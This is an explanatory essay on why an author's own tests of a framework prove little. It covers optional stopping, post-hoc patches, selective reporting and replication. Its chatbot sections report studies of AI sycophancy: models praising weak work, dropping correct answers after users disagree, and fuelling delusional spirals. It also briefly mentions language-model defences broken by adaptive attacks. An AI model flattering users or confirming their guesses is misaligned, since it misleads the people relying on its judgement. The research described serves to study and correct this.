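Suppose the five signs fail one fresh challenge in ten. If the consultant commits to exactly ten challenges, the framework passes them all with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the consultant instead keeps going until the framework passes ten in a row, each attempt at a run has a 35% chance of succeeding. The consultant then needs about 2.87 attempts on average, of which 1.87 end in a failure. Since one challenge in ten is a failure, that takes about 19 challenges on average.

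Given enough time, an author who stops at the first run of ten passes will always have one to report. Even with time for only 40 challenges, this flawed framework has about a 94% chance of producing one. Ten passes in ten planned challenges would give a likelihood ratio of 2.9 in favour of a sound framework over this flawed one. If the consultant had time for 40 challenges and the client hears only about the final run, the ratio falls to about 1.06.

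Ten passes in a row are still evidence that a framework isn't much worse. One that failed half of its challenges would need about 2,000 of them, on average, to produce such a run, and few consultants would run that many.

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay suggests the mathematician Mario Lazzarini's estimate of π as a real case. Lazzarini dropped needles on a ruled surface and counted how many crossed a line. His estimate was correct to six decimal places, far more accurate than random throws should produce. The commenter thinks he worked in batches of a size that could produce the fraction 355/113, which is very close to π, and stopped when it came up.

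### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Bayesians and error statisticians disagree about whether a researcher's reason for stopping affects what the data show. Suppose the consultant uses the five signs to predict how 12 projects will end, and gets nine right and three wrong, with the last miss on the twelfth project. If the consultant had planned to make 12 predictions, someone guessing by coin toss would get at least nine right 7.3% of the time. If the consultant had planned to stop at the third miss, someone guessing by coin toss would take at least 12 predictions to reach it only 3.3% of the time. Researchers often call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 5%, so the same 12 predictions are significant under the second plan but not the first.

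Many Bayesians find this absurd. A coin tosser has one chance in 4,096 of producing that exact sequence of hits and misses, whichever plan the consultant had in mind. The plan doesn't change the sequence's probability for a good framework either, so the likelihood ratio is the same. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* defends the general rule that the decision to stop collecting data doesn't affect the strength of the evidence.

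Error statisticians reply that a researcher who can stop at any time can prove almost anything. Suppose a researcher repeatedly tests for an effect that doesn't exist as the data come in, planning to stop at the first significant result. According to *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, the chance of a false alarm is 5% with one test, 19% with ten and 32% with 50. If the researcher never stops testing without a significant result, a false alarm is certain. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, one of van Dongen's co-authors, has written that mathematical analysis contradicts the feeling that this is cheating. Mayo answers that his analysis starts from the Bayes factor, which ignores stopping rules by design, so it can't show that ignoring them is right.

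Bayesians have some protection against false alarms. If a researcher fixes two exact hypotheses beforehand and the first is true, the chance of ever reaching 20-to-1 evidence for the second is at most one in 20, however long the researcher continues testing. Mayo notes that this guarantee covers only a very limited case. Some Bayesians also see a problem with optional stopping. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) finds that the problem depends on the prior probabilities and can arise when researchers use default or convenient ones.

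The client can mostly ignore this dispute, because it concerns readers who have the complete record. A Bayesian who saw all of the consultant's 19 or so challenges would usually see at least one failure, and would know that the framework was flawed regardless of why the consultant stopped. But if they hear only about the last ten passes, they must account for how the consultant got them, just as they must account for how the consultant chose the challenges, so the stopping rule matters to Bayesians too.

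### Passing the cases that prompted the repairs

Suppose the original five signs failed 12 of the 40 challenges, and the consultant patched the framework after each failure. The consultant then ran all 40 challenges on the final version, which passed every one. If the write-up leaves out the earlier failures and patches, the sentence "the framework survived all 40 challenges" is still true of the final version.

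Twelve of these passes provide no new evidence. If the framework failed on a government project and the consultant added "except in government", the new version was certain to pass that challenge, whether or not it was sound. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known evidence accommodation, as opposed to prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), many of them hold that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it.

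A stricter rule is that evidence used to construct a theory can't support that theory at all. Evidence that meets this rule is called "use-novel". *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo, 2008) traces the idea to the philosophers Alan Musgrave and John Worrall.

The 28 challenges that the original version passed are a harder case, because philosophers disagree about what makes evidence novel. One account in *The Paradox of Predictivism* requires that nobody knew the evidence when the theory was proposed. None of the 40 challenges would then be new evidence for the final version. Another account, which seems better, requires only that nobody built the theory to fit the evidence. The oddities in Mercury's orbit counted in Einstein's favour even though astronomers had known about them for more than fifty years when he explained them. On this account the 28 can count for the final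 version too, but only if the consultant ignored them while writing the patches. A careful consultant would instead have checked each patch against those challenges and changed any patch that made the framework fail one.

Mayo thinks it is sometimes fine to use the same data twice. In an example she takes from two of her critics, Marsha measures her desk with a tape and concludes that it is 150 centimetres long, give or take one. She chose that conclusion to fit the measurement, so the two were certain to agree. But her method would very rarely give a wrong length, which makes the measurement good evidence for her conclusion. The same is true of using a DNA match to identify a criminal.

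By this standard, we should judge a patch on how easily the consultant could have written it for a framework that was wrong. If the consultant answers every break by adding an exception, the patched framework's fit with the data is no evidence that the framework is right. Some repairs are better because they can be checked separately from the result that prompted them. The physicists who seemed to have found neutrinos travelling faster than light looked for a fault because of that result, but they could then examine the cable itself.

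### The fourth bridge

Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes an engineer whose first bridge collapses after a day. The second stands for three days, and the third for two weeks, until the first rainstorm. The fourth has stood for a month and survived two rainstorms, and Schneier asks whether anybody should trust it.

Schneier once had a client with no training in cryptography who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the company broke the new version in two days. The company also broke the third version, but the fourth survived the 40 hours that the contract allowed, and the client was happy.

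Schneier thinks the client was in one way worse off than at the start. The first version was obviously bad, and any competent cryptographer could have shown that. The fourth came with a written report that professionals had failed to break it in 40 hours, and a cryptographer who looked at it for a few days would probably find nothing, though it could still have had a serious flaw. The contract set the time limit, so nobody had cheated about when to stop, but 40 hours was too short a test to show much about a cipher.

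Schneier accepts repairing a design after each break, which is how most good cryptographic systems became good. The designers of IPSec, a standard for protecting internet traffic, proposed ideas in public and changed them when other people broke them. But many people worked hard on IPSec because they knew it would be important. Few people will ever study a private cipher, or the five signs, that closely.

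### Estimating the flaws that remain

The breaks can be used to estimate the chance of finding another flaw. Suppose the consultant's 12 breaks came from 12 different flaws, each found once. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of flaws found exactly once by the number of challenges. This gives 12/40, so before the repairs, the next challenge of the same kind had about a 30% chance of revealing a new flaw.

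This works because, if the 40 challenges were put in random order, the last one would expose a flaw that the other 39 missed only if no other challenge had found that flaw, which is true of 12 of the 40. If the 12 breaks had instead come from four flaws, each found three times, the last challenge would never expose a new flaw and the estimate would be zero. With only 40 challenges the estimate is rough, and a true figure of 20% or 40% would not be surprising.

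The original framework failed 12 of its 40 challenges, or 30%. If each repair cures only the flaw that prompted it, the final version will pass all 40 old challenges but still fail about 30% of fresh ones, because flaws that nobody has found yet remain. It would then have less than a 3% chance of passing ten fresh challenges in a row, so a client would learn far more from ten fresh passes than from the 40 old ones.

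The method can also help when testing has found no flaws. Software testers often use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to another program to try to make it crash. *STADS* (2018) treats this as a search for new species, where each route through the program's code is a species. In one example, a fuzzer ran on image-reading software for 12 hours and tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, but 447 routes had come up exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new route was therefore about 447 in 63.6 million, or seven in a million. A new kind of crash would also count as a new species, so the chance of finding one could be no higher than that. After another 12 hours, the figure had fallen below one in a million.

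The consultant could do something similar by sorting the projects into kinds. If 25 of the 40 were the only one of their kind, such as the only airport or the only bank merger, there is about a 62% chance that the next project will be of a kind the consultant has never tried. But all of these estimates hold only if future challenges come from the same source as past ones. They leave out inputs that the fuzzer can't generate and projects that the consultant wouldn't think of.

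### Repairs that predict something new

A repair can reduce the 30% if it also fixes flaws that nobody has found. Such a repair must have implications for cases other than the one that prompted it, and Lakatos thought that good repairs have them.

In a radio talk, Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, called a research programme progressive if it leads to the discovery of new facts, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit facts they already know. His best example of progress is Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return about 72 years later. It did, after both men were dead. (Lakatos says Halley was right to the minute, but Halley gave only an approximate date.)

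His example of degeneration is Marxism. Marxists predicted that the working class would grow poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with each other. Lakatos thought these predictions were bold and saw nothing wrong with making them. He objected that Marxists explained each failed prediction afterwards and never successfully predicted anything surprising.

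Limiting the five signs to private companies after the hospital succeeded would be a degenerating repair, because it only removes a prediction. Saying that the hospital succeeded because it had all its staff from the start adds a prediction that private projects that start fully staffed, such as a software upgrade by a company's own employees, will also survive budget changes. If they do, the repair has passed a test that its author didn't design it to pass, and if they don't, the client learns that the repair was wrong.

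Lakatos did not think anyone could apply this standard immediately, because a new programme may need decades before it predicts anything. He thought people could honestly keep working on a degenerating programme in the hope of improving it, if they kept the record public. So the consultant can go on patching the five signs for years, as long as clients can see the patches.

### Challenges that never reach the report

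The easiest way for an author to get an unbroken record is to leave out the failures. If a framework fails one challenge in ten, an author needs about 670 challenges, on average, to get 40 passes in a row, but only about 44 to collect 40 passes and drop the failures.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) shows how much an honest-looking report can hide. It presents a real experiment in which listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" supposedly made people younger. The report said that 20 students had listened to either that song or an instrumental. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference.

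Everything in the report was true, but it left out much of what the researchers had done. They had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song. They had also asked many other questions, including ones about political orientation and the square root of 100, and had checked the results after roughly every ten students without deciding beforehand when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was no longer significant.

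Simmons and colleagues also simulated experiments with no real effect. When a researcher started with ten people in each of two groups and tested again each time one person was added to each group, up to 50 per group, the false positive rate was 22% instead of 5%. Combining a milder form of this flexible stopping with three other freedoms, such as choosing which groups to compare, raised the rate to 61%. They cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted looking at their results before deciding when to stop.

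These researchers wanted to find an effect. An author attacking their own framework wants to find nothing, and scientists are sometimes in that position too. For example, an economist who thinks a law raised wages may run a placebo test, which repeats the analysis for a year before the law existed. An effect in that year suggests a flaw in the method, though even with a perfect method, about 5% of such tests should come out significant by chance.

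A placebo test looks for an effect where none should exist, so even a sound method will produce a significant result about 5% of the time at the 5% level. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, examined 377 papers and found that on average only 3.1% of the reported placebo tests were significant. If every reassuring result was published, about two in five of the unwelcome ones must be missing. Some of the methods were presumably flawed, so the missing share is probably higher. In about 99% of the papers, the authors concluded that their placebo tests supported their method.

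Biologists seem to do the same. Randomly assigned groups of animals will sometimes differ by chance in a way that could distort the experiment, for instance if one group has larger males. Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, looked at 250 articles on animal behaviour that reported checking for such differences. At least 12 should have reported one, but only four did. Chuard and colleagues think researchers most likely left out checks with unwelcome results, though some may have adjusted their data until the difference disappeared.

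Authors may not be responsible for all the missing results, since reviewers can also reject a paper because it failed a check. In *Sniff Tests as a Screen in the Publication Process*, Snyder and Zhuo (2018) collected nearly 30,000 published checks of this general kind, which they call "sniff tests" because failing one is bad news for the author and the standards for passing are informal. The consultant's 40 challenges fit that description, but no reviewer will ask to see the others.

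Simmons and colleagues suggest using the word "only" as a simple remedy for missing details. A researcher who writes that participants "reported only their age and gender" is lying if the study asked about anything else. The consultant could likewise write, "These are the only challenges I tried, and I made no changes to the framework after the first one." That would be a lie if the consultant had quietly dropped other challenges. The statement wouldn't cover objections that the consultant thought of, disliked, and never counted as challenges.

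## Does asking a chatbot to attack the framework make the test independent?

An author with no colleague to act as critic can paste the framework into a chatbot and ask for its flaws, but the test is still self-administered. Suppose the consultant does this and adds to the write-up that the five signs also survived an attack by a leading AI model. The chatbot has no financial stake in the framework, and its training data certainly covered railways, but the consultant still wrote the request, decided which objections were serious, chose when to stop and reported the result.

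Asking again takes almost no effort, so the rule for when to stop matters more. If a chatbot has a 50% chance of spotting a flaw each time, independently of its other reviews, a consultant who asks up to five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one review that misses it.

### Advice for people with a breakthrough

In 2025 eggsyntax, a user of the online forum LessWrong, posted *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide for people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. Its warning signs include that the chatbot confirmed the breakthrough over a long conversation and that the person has never published in the field. The chatbot may also have told them that their doubts show the idea is valid.

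The guide's first step is to give the idea to a different model, from a new account or with memory switched off. The suggested prompt is a request for critical analysis that doesn't reveal whose work it is, because chatbots often validate work that users present as their own. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to match their answers to what the user believes or wants at the expense of the truth. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which first-person wording increased sycophancy.

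The author should also decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it, for the same reason that the consultant should write down in advance what would count as a break. The guide warns against showing a critical answer to the original chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away. In a long discussion, the new chatbot may start doing the same. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a study in which models tested in 2025 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. So if the consultant argues with the chatbot about the hospital, it may end up agreeing even if the consultant is wrong.

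The guide then tells authors to turn the idea into a specific prediction and test it. One commenter objected that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or experiment. The guide's author mostly agreed, but feared that readers who had been fooled would assume they were among the exceptions.

### Wason's task with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of Wason's 2, 4, 6 task in which a chatbot, running OpenAI's GPT-5.1, supplied sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule, and rated how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot then showed them two more sets, and they guessed and rated again after each. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. Each participant was randomly given one of five versions of the chatbot.

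| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sets of even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| Showed sets that broke the guess but fitted the rule | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed sets that fitted both the guess and the rule | 8.4% |
| Ran the task with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one with instructions to confirm people's guesses. It also raised people's confidence by an average of 5.4 points out of 100, although hardly any of them were right. Among those who saw random sets, confidence fell by 56.8 points. Most of them never found the rule, but they learned that their guess was wrong.

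The puzzle was abstract and participants had nothing at stake, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a framework somebody cares about. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), which makes the size of the fall in confidence less certain.

The method in the table's second row is the closest to asking a chatbot to attack a framework, and it did only half as well as random sets, possibly because its sets stayed close to the guess. Against "goes up by two", the chatbot might show 2, 8, 14, which still lets a person switch to "goes up in equal steps". A random set such as 20, 4, 16 rules out both guesses. The consultant might therefore learn more by asking for a varied list of large projects before mentioning the five signs than by asking for counterexamples to them.

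### Why a careful reasoner is misled too

Batista and Griffiths also prove that examples drawn from a person's own guess can mislead them even if they weigh evidence perfectly. Suppose a person has seen 2, 4, 6 and thinks two rules are equally likely, "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers". Suppose also that one in ten random sets of even numbers goes up by two. The person is equally likely to name either rule, and the chatbot draws its next example from the one they name.

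If they name the narrow rule, the chatbot shows them a set like 8, 10, 12, whichever rule is true. They assume the set was drawn from the true rule, which would make it ten times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one. Their confidence in the narrow rule therefore rises from 50% to 91%, and after three such sets it reaches 99.9%.

If they name the broad rule, nine times out of ten they see a set that refutes the narrow one. Averaged over people who name either rule, confidence in the narrow rule is 0.55 × 91%, which is 50% again. An impartial chatbot would have drawn its example from the true rule. If that was the broad one, average confidence in the narrow rule would have fallen to 9%. The proof extends this result to any set of rules, provided that people name each rule as often as they believe it. Individuals become surer of the rule they happened to name first, but the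 group gets no closer to the truth.

This depends on the person not knowing where the examples come from. Someone who knew would learn nothing from them, and so wouldn't become more confident. But a chatbot that flatters only some of the time is harder to allow for. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated ideal reasoners who each talked to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In some rounds the chatbot picked whichever fact best supported the user's stated view. Even when it could mention only true facts, and users knew that it might be flattering them, they became 99% sure of something false more often than with an impartial chatbot. Yudkowsky's clever arguer can likewise mislead people without lying about the box, by choosing which facts to mention.

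Real users can also suspect flattery and keep spiralling. Chandra and colleagues mention Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, and whose spiral continued after he began to suspect that his chatbot was sycophantic. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. Those logs came from people in such spirals, so these messages are probably much less common in ordinary conversations.

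### Praise where there is no answer key

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured flattery in more ordinary exchanges. They gave models contributions of known quality from users of varying ability, and compared the praise in each reply with what the contribution deserved. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 praised excessively in 53.9% of replies and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.9%. Claude's rate was 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions, both of which had correct answers. Human raters found a similar gap in GPT-5.4's replies, with excessive praise in about half of those on moral reasoning and at most 1% of those on economics and chemistry.

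The models' praise also varied much less than the quality of the work. Deserved praise rose nearly 200-fold from the least to the most deserving contributions, but GPT-5.4's actual praise rose only about fourfold. An author testing a framework asks more or less "What do you think?", and adding that question to a message roughly doubled how often GPT-5.4 praised excessively, from 7.1% to 15.2%.

How much praise is excessive is a matter of judgement, and newer models may differ. But the contrast between subjects is so large that it probably matters for frameworks. A claim about chemistry has a known answer that the model may have learned, whereas the five signs, like a new ethical theory, have none. If the consultant's chatbot calls the five signs "a strong, nuanced framework", it might well have given a worthless one nearly the same praise, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But a model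 can praise a framework and still point out a real flaw, so the consultant should skip the verdict and read the objections.

### Does a fresh session help?

There is some evidence that models overlook mistakes in their own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same errors either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. Across 14 older open models, the correction rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. At that rate, a model that fixed 80% of the errors in a user's message would fix about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models were able to correct these errors but usually didn't try.

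Models were much worse at spotting errors they had made naturally. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if they came from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model that made a mistake because it lacked some knowledge will still lack it in a new session, much as Knight and Leveson's students could not have tested for a case they had never thought of.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared fresh and continuing sessions. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, insert 150 errors into them, and then review them. Each review's score combined the share of errors it found with the share of its findings that were correct. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only a second review in the same session did clearly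 worse, at 21.7%.

Song first reported that fresh sessions beat all the alternatives. An audit of the records then showed that in one run, 92% of the descriptions of supposed findings were already in the script that saved the results, so nobody could tell whether the model had produced them. Without that run, the advantage over a single self-review was no longer significant. Song also withdrew the claim that the ranking held in all three runs, because fresh sessions came first in only one. The study is small and has a single author, who published the audit even though it weakened the result.

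These experiments suggest that a fresh session alone won't find many more errors. The LessWrong guide may still be right about fresh sessions, because its main worry is flattery that builds up over a long conversation. Song's fresh reviews found 27% of the planted errors, and about seven in ten of their findings matched no planted error, though some of those may have been real defects. An author who asks for an attack can therefore expect mostly mistaken objections, and may dismiss a valid one along with the rest.

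### Does a second model help?

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), GPT-5.4 reviewed the same 30 pieces. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker model from another company was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

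The two reviews in the mixed pair missed 65 of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 54. If a framework has one flaw like these, both models will miss it 43% of the time. Surviving both reviews therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in the framework's favor, even if a perfect judge sorts the real objections from the false ones. A client who began with 10% confidence in the framework would end with about 20%.

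Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another's answers, it marked their shared errors as correct, which made weaker models look better than they were.

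*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

Given that last figure, a consultant who uses several models as critics shouldn't count how many approve of the five signs, because one correct objection is enough to refute the framework even if fourteen models miss it. But it is hard to tell which objection is correct.

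### Models that find real errors

AI models do find mistakes that experts have missed. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems published by the research group Epoch AI. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch revised or removed 147 of the 350 after people checked the findings. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of the authors checked 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26.

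Some models miss errors much more often than others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 real preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The table shows four results from astrophysics. The last two columns apply these results to a framework, assuming that if it is flawed, it has one flaw like the planted errors, and that nobody mistakes a false alarm for a real flaw.

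| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Likelihood ratio if it finds nothing | A 10% chance of being sound becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 11.9% | 1.14 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence request | 36.7% | 1.58 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 60.5% | 2.53 | 22% |
| Skepthical, a system that runs code and reads cited papers | 70.6% | 3.40 | 27% |

A consultant who reports that "an AI model" found no flaws therefore leaves out most of what a client needs to know. The request matters too, since a 978-line set of instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%. GPT-5.5 with those instructions had the best result on the machine-learning papers, 81.1%.

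A reviewer could check for all of these errors, such as a wrong sign or a misreported citation. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out harder questions, such as whether a paper's idea is important. *K2-Horizon* (2026) adds that errors inserted on purpose can differ from those that arise in practice. A model that catches four out of five inserted errors might still accept the consultant's assumption that all large projects fail for the same reasons.

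One way to improve AI reviews is to separate finding possible errors from judging them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called OSVerify. One AI agent goes through a proof in smaller and smaller pieces and lists everything that might be wrong, and another judges each suspected error separately. The tests used attempts at research-level problems and a deliberately weak model, and allowed at most 5% of correct proofs to be rejected. OSVerify rejected 58% of the wrong proofs, compared with 36% for pooling 16 overall verdicts from the model. Pooling more verdicts eventually stopped helping.

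With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OpenAI's own review had missed these mistakes and that experts confirmed them, though the papers' main conclusions still held after revision.

Liu also describes an early draft of *On The Manin Constant* (2026), which proves a number theory conjecture that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve independent rounds of checks, using Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error. OSVerify then found one using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. If each of the twelve rounds had a one in three chance of finding the error, regardless of what the others found, they would all have missed it less than 1% of the time. The newer models probably shared a tendency to miss the error, which a more systematic search could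 find. Liu helped to develop OSVerify and to write the proof, and presumably chose a striking example, but it still shows that twelve clean reviews can be weak evidence that a proof is correct.

### A checker that nobody can flatter

For some frameworks, an author can avoid the problem of flattery altogether by using Lean, a formal language for mathematics with a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on who submits the proof. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) drew on an AI-written manuscript but based its result on a formal proof rather than on the manuscript's text. A second, independent program also checked that proof.

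A proof checker confirms only the formal statement that someone typed in. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean code, that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Liu, critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the informal one. Answering that question requires a person who understands both statements.

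The five signs are out of a proof checker's reach, because no formal definition settles whether a sponsor has lost interest.

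## What happens when outsiders test what authors have passed?

Only the consultant has tested the five signs. In a few fields, though, outsiders have retested work that had passed its authors' tests, and they have often retested enough of it to count the failures.

### Defences for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. Changes too small for a person to notice can make it mistake a panda for a gibbon. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Many have proposed defences against them, and their papers usually report that the defence held when the authors attacked it themselves.

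In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at one leading conference that were claimed to stop an attacker with full access to the classifier but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on an effect that made the usual attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool. Those attacks change a picture in small steps, using the classifier's gradient to work out which changes will help fool it, and the seven defences mostly hid that gradient. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They used only the kind of attacker that each defence's own authors had said it could withstand.

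Researchers then began to expect authors to try adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. This is hard to do well. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gave advice on it because "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect". *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported attacks that got past 13 more published defences, although their authors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and each attack needed careful tuning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result for language models, where 12 defences failed against attackers who adapted to them, although most had been reported as nearly unbreakable by their authors.

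These numbers probably overstate how often such defences fail. Someone who tries to break a defence and fails has little to publish, and Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 to illustrate different strategies, not to represent the field. The 2018 result is better evidence because it covers all nine defences of its kind, including the two that didn't rely on the effect. One of those two came from Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT. Mądry later co-authored both the 2019 advice and the 2020 attacks, so at least one person who was good at testing other people's defences had also built one that withstood testing.

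### Other people's experiments

A replication is a repeat of an experiment with new evidence, often by someone other than its author.

The largest recent project is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). The researchers randomly selected papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018 that reported a positive result, such as a difference between two groups. They completed replications for 164 papers. The replications found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original for 49% of these papers, no significant effect for 40%, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 10%.

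Bad luck can explain only a little of this. Most of the replications were large enough that roughly nine in ten should have succeeded if the original effects were real and as big as reported. But many of the effects may be real and smaller. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means one perfectly predicts the other. At those sizes, a technique that seemed to explain about 6% of the differences between people would explain about 1%. The original claim may still be right if it was only that an effect exists, but a manager who paid for the technique because of the larger figure has been misled.

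The project's headline figure also depends on how one defines success. Thirteen measures of success gave rates between 29% and 75%. The highest came from pooling each replication with the original study, which makes the author's own test part of the evidence used to judge it.

An outsider may also have tested something slightly different. The project's researchers give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama to study political behaviour in the United States. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about. If the new result differs, the author can fairly ask whether it was the same experiment.

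Some failures of this kind are still useful to know about. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (Laws, 2016) describes a project in which one laboratory gave ten of its unpublished experiments on moral judgement to 25 other research teams. In one experiment, people had judged a customer who left a full tip in pennies more harshly than one who left less money in notes. That result replicated consistently in the United States but not abroad. Of the other nine, six replicated fully, one replicated with a smaller effect, and two found no support. The laboratory had invited the teams, so they were not hostile, and no one had picked the findings for being famous or suspicious. Testing the penny result in a new country revealed a limit to it, and testing the five signs on a railway might do the same for them.

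How researchers choose studies greatly affects the replication rate. Laws compares a project in which 77% of findings replicated with another in which 36% did. The first deliberately included some findings that others had already replicated. The second tried to replicate 100 findings from three leading psychology journals, leaving out studies that needed rare equipment or participants. The 2026 project started from a random draw, which makes it a better guide than either, but it too completed only the replications that someone was able and willing to do.

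Replication rates in medicine are also low. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of laboratories that reported in 2025, repeated dozens of biomedical experiments from Brazilian papers. Between 15% and 45% of them replicated, depending on the criterion.

### When the original authors repeat the work

The closest comparison to the consultant's situation is between authors who repeat their own experiments and strangers who repeat them. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, searched the complete history of 100 psychology journals for the word "replication" and read 500 of the articles that used it. About 340 reported an actual replication. About 92% of the replications succeeded when at least one of the original authors took part, compared with about 65% when none did.

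If the two groups of findings were equally good and strangers always reached the right verdict, then about 35 in every 100 findings were wrong, and the original authors caught only eight of those 35, or about 23%. A success by the original authors would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

However, the gap could arise without any leniency. Suppose authors' own replications also succeed 65% of the time, but authors publish only one in six of their failures. Journals would then contain about 65 successes for every six failures, which is about 92% again. In that case, authors would be catching their mistakes but not reporting most of them, and their published successes would be good evidence, provided they didn't repeat each experiment until it worked. The published record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

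Outsiders may also prefer to repeat findings they already doubt, which would lower their success rate. The articles that Makel and colleagues found are also not typical. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* reports that a database search for the word misses over 80% of the articles whose authors describe a replication, because databases store so little of each article. Nobody knows whether the missing articles would widen or narrow the gap.

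Authors' own tests can still be useful evidence. Grant, Snook and Button (2025), in *Replication, a Hallmark of Good Science*, simulated the research process to see which features of a study predict that a replication will succeed. Success was most likely when the original author had already replicated the finding once. This makes sense because repeating a study can expose a fluke, which rarely happens twice, whoever runs the study. But a repeat by the same person is much less likely to reveal a mistake that the person makes every time, such as wording a question so that it suggests the answer.

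### Therapies tested by people who prefer them

Psychotherapy researchers often compare a treatment they believe in, or even invented, with one they don't favour. This preference is called researcher allegiance. In 1999 Lester Luborsky and colleagues rated which treatment the researchers favoured in each of 29 comparisons, using the researchers' publications and the opinions of the researchers and their colleagues. The correlation between allegiance and results was 0.85, so someone who knew only which treatment the researchers preferred could have made a good guess at which would do better.

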